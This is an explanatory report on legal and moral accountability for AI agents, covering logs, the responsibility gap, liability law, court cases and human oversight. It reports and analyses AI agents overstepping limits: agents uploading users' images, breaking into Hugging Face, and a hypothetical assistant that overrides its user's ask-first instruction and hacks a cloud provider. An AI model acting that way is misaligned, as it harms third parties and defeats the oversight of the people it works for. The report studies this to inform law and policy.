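Keeping an agent's full logs for years would put users at risk, since the logs can contain whatever the user gave the agent. OpenAI found 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting services, according to Mediafax. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the full text after a few weeks but keep the short entries for a year or more. The short entries would also be much quicker to search than 50 petabytes.

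Outsiders could then ask about an act without reading anyone's data. In May, for example, RubyGems could have sent the large agent operators the fingerprint of one package and its upload time. Each operator would have searched its log for the fingerprint and answered yes or no, with a contact address. This service is only a sketch, and it would need protection against abuse. A shop might ask whether Ana's agent had visited a divorce lawyer's website. B should therefore answer a platform only about acts on that platform, and disclose Ana's name only if a court or regulator requires it.

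Two companies could compare secret lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the items on both lists. Hugging Face and OpenAI could have compared credentials this way, but only after OpenAI had noticed that its agents held some. An operator could also falsely answer no. The auditor could detect this later by checking the full log against the stored fingerprints, but only if the operator had recorded the act.

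The operator of the Matplotlib agent would have had no reason to join such a scheme. He kept the log on his own virtual machine, where he could delete it. An investigator would have to start with GitHub's records of the account, then ask each model company for the text its models had generated for the agent and for the customer's payment details. If the operator had run a downloaded model at home, the model companies would have had no records to hand over.

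## Whether responsibility can go missing

Even a complete set of logs may not settle who must answer for an agent's act. Suppose Ana's agent has bought the €180 wheel despite her €120 limit, and everyone agrees on what happened. B can still say that it never told the agent to overspend and couldn't have known that it would. If C, D and E can say something similar, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the €60 overspend.

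### Accountability as a relationship

The definition of accountability given earlier is close to the one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the political scientist Mark Bovens. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must give the explanation, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a journalist, which can question and judge the actor. The obligation can be informal, and the forum need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible.

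Openness alone doesn't meet this definition. If B published the log of Ana's order on its website, anyone could read it, but nobody would have the job of examining it or the power to demand an explanation.

Identification is necessary because a forum must be able to reach someone to question them, but it doesn't require a legal name. Shop E could take a €1,000 deposit from an anonymous operator, hear their explanation by email when something goes wrong, and keep part of the deposit if the explanation is poor.

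Identification is also not enough for accountability, as the shell company behind five hundred mistaken orders showed. OpenAI's statement to a newspaper about RubyGems didn't oblige it to answer the registry's questions. Bovens would accept that the press can be an informal forum and that bad publicity is a consequence, so OpenAI was accountable to some degree.

### The responsibility gap

B's excuse has a philosophical version. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some acts of learning machines, nobody can justly bear responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

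1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
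4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that a person lacks.
5. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of its acts to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

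Unlike the lift, an agent like Ana's usually runs on a model that stays fixed while it works, so B can test the same version that Ana will use. But B still can't predict each act, because the agent reads whatever pages it finds and the same input can produce different outputs.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for a risk without predicting each of the agent's acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so deployers ought to know that this can happen. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the deployer.

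Suppose B's agents place a million orders a month, and tests show that one order in ten thousand breaks the customer's limit. B can expect about a hundred overspends a month without knowing whether Ana's order will be among them. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote, on the grounds that 97% of lifts working almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility for a risk doesn't depend on a guarantee. A bus company that skips its brake checks is responsible for the crash even if it could not have predicted which bus would crash.

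This reply depends on how broadly one describes the harm. "The agent may spend more than the limit" fairly describes a risk B should have planned for, whereas "something may go wrong with money" would cover almost anything. Some conduct is also new. Few people would have predicted that agents would use DseWiki as a message board, so the first operator this happens to has a reasonable excuse, but the second has a much weaker one if the first published what happened.

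### Releasing what one cannot control

Control raises a similar problem. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it didn't advertise their dangers properly. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

For Ana, the main point is that B could control whether the model had a way to pay €180, even though it could not control what the model chose. Ordinary software can compare a price with a limit and block the payment, with no machine learning involved, but B chose to release the agent without that check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports the view that a party needs both knowledge and control to be accountable, but also notes that legal responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the party took. The risk of a payment over the limit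 was foreseeable, and B did not take a simple precaution against it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when foresight and control are both weak. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law on compensating harm can generally handle cases where either the user controls the result or the developer can foresee the uses and harms. Suppose Ana instead has an agent that she runs at home, with a long memory and dozens of add-ons, and she tells it to save her money on cycling. Six months later, it is reselling used parts in her name, and one of them breaks. Ana had little control over this, and the volunteers who wrote the software could hardly have foreseen it.

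Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require a party to pay compensation even if it was not at fault. This is called strict liability. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that breaks away from the party that made it. Strict liability could make that party pay for what the AI does, even if the party couldn't have foreseen or prevented the break.

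So the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias claims. It is mainly a gap in blame, which arises when careful people release something that fails in a truly new way. Society already accepts such gaps for other accidents and, as Matthias himself notes, spreads the cost of those accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to locate when many people share it. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. One is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a system, it may not be obvious who is to blame for a failure. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and selling software on terms that exclude liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her account to machine learning, where one company may build on a model that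 another company trained on a third party's data.

Agents add more contributors, some of them not human. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent's conduct can result from its standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text, and what tools and other agents return.

In Ana's case, assume that she had told the agent to stop asking for approval and that B didn't pass her limit on to D:

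| Party | Its excuse | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She set a limit | Kept approvals switched on |
| B, builder and operator | The model ignored the limit | Blocked payments above €120 and sent D the limit |
| C, model developer | It can't check every customer's use of the model | Measured how often the model ignores limits, and told B |
| D, payment agent | Nobody told it about the limit | Refused payment requests that came without one |
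| E, the shop | The order was valid | Very little |

All the excuses are true, but Ana, B and D could each have prevented the overspend alone. This differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody had enough control.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands inside an organisation. The forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each member for their own contribution. These methods work less well for a chain of companies. B, C, D and E have no common head. Letting Ana claim from any of them would be unfair to E, and working out each company's exact share would cost far more than €60.

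Treating B as a single actor seems best. Ana wouldn't have to find out which of B's engineers left out the check. B knew her limit, chose the model and the payment service, and could prevent the mistake cheaply. B could refund her and then try to recover part of the money from C or D under their contracts.

This doesn't work for every case of many hands. In the earlier example of ten thousand agents driving up the price of a wheel, no operator made a mistake, so there may be no one to blame. A rule could still give marketplaces a duty to watch for future surges and slow them down.

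### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The staff shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the filter that started the accident, but headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.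 The pilots made serious errors, as she accepts, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up, and the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

Human operators don't always take the blame when an automated system fails. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its software and manufacturer rather than on the technicians. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become "crumple zones" right after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 cases became public only after months of inquiry. She analyses a handful of cases and public perceptions of blame, so her work can't show how often operators are blamed or how courts would decide.

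Ana could easily end up in this position. Suppose she had left approvals on, and B's agent had sent her forty requests that day. The request for the wheel shows a photo and a large green button, with the price further down the page. She taps the button, and B's log records that the customer approved a payment of €180. She did approve it, and she could have scrolled down. But B designed the screen and chose how often to interrupt her, and it knew that the price was above her limit and could have put a warning at the top.

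### Agents as legal persons

If no suitable human can be found, the agent itself might be held responsible. This could involve treating it as a legal person, which is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers could give agents only the parts of this status that solve a practical problem. An agent might be subject to penalties without having the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

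Leibo and colleagues' strongest example is an agent that outlives its owner. Suppose a bicycle dealer sets up an agent that resells parts and pays for its own server from the profits. The dealer dies, but the agent keeps running, and a year later it takes €400 from a buyer and sends nothing. If the law had required the agent to register as a legal person with €5,000 of its own, the buyer could sue the agent and collect the €400 from that money. Leibo and colleagues compare this with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. They doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, since sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies.

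Lawsuits against ships are a weaker precedent for AI personhood than they seem. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that suing a ship or a cargo gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but doesn't make the property a legal person. They think, for other reasons, that some future AI systems may fit badly into the legal category of objects.

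Leibo and colleagues also draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could use for business. Slaves had this fund even though, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes, they were not legal persons and creditors claimed against the master. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the deal, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund.

Critics fear that personhood for AI agents would let people escape their own obligations. *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist's essay first published by Undark (2026) and republished by Truthdig, calls this "responsibility laundering" because a person can say that the agent did it. The essay argues that an agent can produce an apology but can't truly bear a penalty or repair the damage. It would require a publicly named human who sets the limits of an agent's authority, can always stop the agent, and remains answerable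 even when the agent exceeds those limits.

Leibo and colleagues could reply that their example has no named human. They propose to penalise the agent only where nobody can identify an owner, so known owners would not escape responsibility. But this would reward owners for becoming hard to find. An operator could put €5,000 into the fund, take out the profits, hide behind a shell company and leave victims to share €5,000 when the agent causes €50,000 of damage.

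Personhood might also deter agents, because an agent that owns property has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a penalised agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. They therefore want registrars to check agents, and model companies to refuse service to any agent without valid credentials. That could work for the dealer's agent, but an operator who wants to hide can run a downloaded model at home and never register.

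Other legal scholars doubt that legal personhood would add much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who finds that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. An agent with such an officeholder already has a human who answers for it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes while humans stay responsible.

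A compensation fund seems worth having, but it doesn't require giving agents personhood. Many countries compensate people injured by untraced drivers from a fund that insured drivers pay for, without treating the car as a person. A similar fund, paid for by a levy on known agent operators, could compensate the dealer's customer and the victims of agents that never registered. Its main drawback is that careful operators would pay for damage caused by those who hide.

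### Whom the rules should bind

If Matthias is right, a rule that punishes B for an agent's unpredictable act is unjust. Lawmakers would have to either ban such agents or allow them and spread the losses through insurance or taxes.

If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, rules should bind whoever releases an agent and can limit it. In the case of Ana's purchase, they should bind B, and also C for what it knows about its model's failures. A person who runs an agent at home would have the same duty, at least for the limits they can set.

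When responsibility is spread across many hands, every company in the chain should be subject to rules, including a duty to pass on limits and keep records, and one company should have to answer the customer first. Elish's cases suggest that Ana's approval should count against her only to the extent that the screen gave her the facts and a real chance to refuse. B would have the duty to design that screen well.

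Under personhood, the rules would formally bind the agent, but in practice they would depend on registrars, model companies and hosting services to turn away unregistered agents. The critics' alternative would bind a named human for each agent. This is simpler, but it provides no remedy for the buyer who paid €400 to a dead man's agent. A compensation fund would provide one, but it would bind only the operators who can already be found.

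## How the law assigns an agent's acts to people and companies

In most countries, an AI agent is not a legal person and so can't owe a duty, be sued or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. A court that finds an agent caused harm therefore has to attribute the harm to a person or company. Legislators wrote few laws with agents in mind, so courts mostly apply older rules about representatives, negligence, faulty products and hacking.

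### A class that opens at midnight

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies some of these rules to a hypothetical case. It reports the views of a working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers and legal scholars, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In the paper's example, company Y provides a personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person would. Y's terms warn that the agent may do unexpected things and state that users remain responsible for its actions. Alice, a customer, lets the agent open a document, stored for her by the cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before buying anything or opening sensitive data she has not already authorised.

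Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has taken its industry's standard precautions. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

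Z and the other customers want compensation. They could try to get it from Alice, from Y, or from the companies that supplied the model and the browser tool.

### Agency law

In law, "agent" has long meant somebody who acts for another person, the principal, in dealings with outsiders. The agent's acts bind the principal if the principal authorised them, expressly or by implication (actual authority). They also bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission (apparent authority). A principal can also become bound by accepting an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification).

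None of this helps Z much. Alice gave no permission for a break-in, and nothing she did could have led Z to think she had. If she woke up, found that she had a place in the class and kept it, she might ratify the booking, but probably not the break-in unless she knew about it.

A more basic obstacle is that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and not as an agent, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm argues that this leaves companies worse off, because nobody can claim that their own tool acted by itself. But treating the assistant as a tool doesn't settle whose tool it was, because Alice gave it the task, while Y built it and decided what it could do.

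Contract law is clearer. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an order placed by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no human reviewed it. Under such a law, Shop E, which did not know about Ana's €120 limit, could probably hold her to the €180 wheel. She would then have to recover the extra €60 from B.

Singapore's courts reached a similar result in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine lost access to outside prices after failing to update some security credentials, so a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the program's author had not known of any mistake when he wrote it. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as an obvious error.

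IMDA's working group left open whether the majority's test suits AI agents, whose steps no programmer chose in advance. The answer would make little difference for Ana, because a wheel for €180 doesn't look like a mistake to anybody who hasn't seen her instructions, though a wheel for €18,000 would.

### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim against Y, Z would have to prove that Y owed Z a duty to take reasonable care, that Y failed to take that care, that this failure caused Z's loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

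It is uncertain whether Y owes Z a duty at all, because Y may never have heard of Z and courts are reluctant to find that a company owes a duty to the whole world. Some members of the working group replied that companies like Y intend their products to be used at scale and routinely have to patch them, so it would be fair to expect them to consider people they don't know.

Whether anyone fell below the standard depends on what each party controlled:

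| Party | What it could have done | Why a claim might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose known failures | It can't anticipate every use of the model |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as designed |
| Y | Test how often the agent breaks instructions or the law, and build in approvals | It may have done all of this |
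| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch it work | She did tell it, and few people would watch it at midnight |

The working group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She should escape liability under that standard because she gave a sensible instruction each time, and an assistant that needs constant watching is not much use.

Causation would be expensive to prove, because the model's training, Y's software and Alice's request all contributed to the break-in. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it understood her instruction and overrode it, so a better instruction would have made no difference. But such text does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision.

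On remoteness, the working group disagreed about whether this type of harm was foreseeable. One member gave the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts, and argued that its owner might not have foreseen the theft but should have foreseen financial loss. Others thought a break-in was an abnormal escalation for an assistant meant for daily errands.

That second view was easier to hold in May 2026, when the paper appeared, than it is now. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has since attributed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which is also a fair description of the midnight case. A company that released Y's assistant today could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable. Z would still have to prove a duty and causation, however, and the working group accepted that the agent might have broken in even if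 every party had taken reasonable care, in which case Z would recover nothing in negligence.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, was a much easier case. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The duty of care was obvious because the passenger was Air Canada's customer and had relied on its website, whereas Z has no such relationship with Y.

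### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. In Singapore these rules cover only a few situations and don't extend to losses from AI. In 2025, a US federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it through their national law from 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while earlier products remain under the previous rules. If a country misses the deadline, someone there generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone, because a directive takes effect through national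 law.

Claimants will find it easier to prove their case than under negligence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates.

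If Alice's case happened in the EU next year, Z's lawyers could easily argue that an assistant that breaks into servers is defective, because it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But the directive compensates only natural persons, so Z, as a company, would get nothing. It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The customers whose documents leaked lost privacy and money, and neither loss is enough by itself to support a claim. They could have claimed if the agent had deleted their family photos instead. Ana couldn't recover her €60 either, because that loss is purely financial.

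The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the volunteers who write OpenClaw. So it should help people whose agent damages a heating system or erases a hard disk, but do little about the kinds of harm that online agents have mostly caused so far.

IMDA's working group discussed other ways to make someone pay without proof of fault. One was to extend to AI agents the rule from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under that rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land must pay for the damage if it escapes. Some members liked the analogy with an agent that gets out of control, but others were unwilling to call an AI assistant dangerous.

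Another idea was to let victims claim from any of a defined set of companies, or from one company that pays first and recovers money from the others. Critics in the group objected that firms would face open-ended claims, and that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be treated the same as one that didn't. Others replied that the careful company also knew that agents are unpredictable and released one anyway. Capping the amount or limiting the rule to consumer products would probably resolve much of the concern about open-ended claims.

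### Computer-misuse law

The midnight break-in looks most like hacking. The US federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. If the CFAA applied here, Z could easily show that the access was unauthorised, but it would struggle to show that anybody intended it, because Alice was asleep and Y didn't know about it.

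Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether an agent's conduct counts as intentional. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists them: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was used. Alice's agent would score highly on the first two. A court could then attribute the intention to Y or another company, much as courts already attribute intentions to corporations. But no court has to follow this test, and it seems harsh to apply it to a criminal charge against people who didn't want the agent to do what it did.

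### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents and the CFAA depended on a different element, which was who had accessed the computer. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. The assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

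Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission to enter even if users have shared their passwords with that party. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continued access after a written demand to stop is unauthorised.

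In March 2026, a federal district court in California applied this rule to Comet. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and the users' consent did not replace that permission. The court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from letting the assistant into the Amazon store while the case continued.

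The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser that contacts Amazon is on the user's computer.

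The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges wrote that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On the evidence before them, the customer was the person using the tool, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. Whether Amazon had withdrawn Perplexity's permission therefore did not matter. The CDAFA also covers causing a computer to be accessed, but the judges reached the same result under it.

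They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, which includes negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In September, the court refused to reconsider its decision, and the case continues in the district court.

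The court's reasoning is weakest on who controls the assistant. The opinion describes the assistant as relying on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A customer who types "find me a bicycle wheel" chooses none of the clicks that follow, so Perplexity and the customer arguably accessed Amazon together. The result still makes sense for a law that can send people to prison, because it prevents a shop from making it a crime to ignore its wishes.

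### A browser on the provider's servers

If Ana asked Muse or one of OpenAI's dots to buy from Amazon, the request would come from a machine that Meta or OpenAI controls. Whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning covers such a request depends on which part of the reasoning one emphasises.

If an agent is a tool and the person directing it does the accessing, it shouldn't matter where the browser runs. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, draws a comparison with *Cablevision*, a case about a remote video recorder. The company owned the machine, but the court held that the customers who pressed the button made the copies. Ana likewise makes the request, and Meta's computer carries it out.

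If the main point is that customers reached Amazon through their own computers, Meta is in a much weaker position. A Meta machine opens the page, and Meta, unlike the assistant, is a company to which the word "whoever" plainly applies. The CDAFA's language about causing access would also cover Meta. Goldman mentions an older case that lends some support to this view, in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. As he understands the disputed facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses.

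Goldman expects courts to examine how a provider helps its users, with no clear line between helping them and acting itself. The provider of a cloud agent seems closer to acting than Comet's provider does, so Meta would be unwise to assume that the ruling protects it. But a test based only on where the browser runs would be odd, because Meta could escape liability by moving the browser to Ana's laptop, even though her request, the model's choices and the effect on Amazon would stay the same.

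### California's AB 316

No customer had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If the law treats an agent as a tool and attributes its acts to whoever used it, the obvious user in this case is OpenAI. The ruling that helped Perplexity could therefore be used against OpenAI.

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the break-in. It wants an order that would stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

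LASST relies partly on California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The section applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff. They can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

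AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a new duty. If the midnight break-in had happened in California, Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. Y could still argue that it owed Z no duty, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault. Alice would lose the same defense because she "used" the AI, so AB 316 doesn't determine which of them is liable.

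It may not help LASST much, because the section refers to harm to the plaintiff, and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Hugging Face, the victim, indicated that it would not sue. LASST therefore argues that it can sue under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The case could end on that point without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent. LASST would also have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the CDAFA requires.

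A state government has fewer of these problems. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

### Two proposals in Congress

Two proposals from October 2026 would change American federal law, which had no statute on liability for AI agents as of November. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA. MeriTalk summarises what it would require:

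- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- **The federal and state attorneys general** could sue to stop either from committing or attempting such offences.

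The bill would remove much of the difficulty about intention, because Z would not have to show that anybody wanted the break-in. The developer of a capable model can hardly deny having reason to know that the model can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

The rule for operators is harder to apply. A person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway, and it is unclear how this applies to software. The word "knowingly" also seems to refer to running the agent, not to knowing what it will do. If Alice counts as an operator, she knowingly ran an agent and could be held liable for what it did while she slept. Hawley presumably doesn't mean to target people like her. Before the bill's announcement, he spoke of users who deploy an agent "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability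 Rules*. Asking whether the user deployed the agent recklessly would be a fairer test, because Alice took sensible precautions.

He also spoke then of companies that design agents recklessly. "Had reason to know" is easier to prove than recklessness and is a low threshold for a crime that could lead to prison. A developer that publishes a model for download would face a further problem, because it can't maintain safeguards that users can remove.

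On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, inviting comments before she introduces a bill. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley and Murphy's bill deals with hacking and relies heavily on prosecutors and attorneys general, while Trahan's draft concentrates on the people harmed. Z would probably care more about Trahan's draft, because a prison sentence for somebody at Y would not compensate Z for the outage.

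Opponents of new rules object to both. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could slow American technology, and many Republicans worry about competition with China. The White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments, which the White House calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

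The objections that IMDA's working group raised to strict liability are more specific, and some apply to the CLAIM Act because it focuses on developers. A model developer often knows least about how a customer will use an agent. If developers pay for most of the damage, operators and users have less reason to be careful. Hawley and Murphy's bill partly avoids this by covering operators too. But the developer can change the model's behaviour for every customer at once, which no user can do. The objection therefore supports sharing liability more than leaving developers out.

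### Contracts and the people outside them

AI companies use their contracts to move losses towards customers, even as legislators discuss moving them towards the companies. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Y's terms did the same to Alice. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility to the next one down, the loss falls on the user, who is usually least able to prevent it.

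A customer with bargaining power can get better terms. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company whose agents buy supplies and whose staff check the purchases once a week could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week. Ana can't negotiate with B, so she depends on the law to limit B's terms. Singapore restricts unfair disclaimers, and the EU's new directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude liability to the injured person for damage that the directive covers. In the United States, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill called the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would bar the enforcement of terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably restrict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

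A contract generally binds only the parties to it, and generally only they can enforce it, under a rule called privity. Neither Z nor the customers whose documents leaked accepted Y's terms, so the sentence that makes Alice responsible can't cancel their claims against Y. Privity also limits what outsiders can do. If the model's developer had promised Y to keep certain safeguards in place and broke the promise, Y could sue over it, but Z couldn't.

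The contract may still determine who pays in the end. If a court orders Y to pay Z €100,000, and Y's terms require users to reimburse it for claims caused by their agents, Y could demand the money from Alice, unless a court found the clause unfair. If the terms instead led Z to sue Alice alone, Z would probably recover very little, because few people who use an assistant to book a class could pay that much.

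## When human oversight of agents works

Alice told her AI agent to ask before it opened sensitive data, but it broke into a company's servers while she was asleep. This attempt at human oversight failed because the agent could carry on without her answer.

People can oversee an agent in four ways. In the case of the bicycle wheel, Ana could:

- approve the order before the agent sends it
- watch the agent while it works
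- intervene, by correcting the agent or stopping it partway
- review the order afterwards and cancel it if it is wrong

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

1. *Power to change the outcome.* A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer none.
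2. *Access to the relevant facts.* The overseer must know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it, but needn't know everything about the system.
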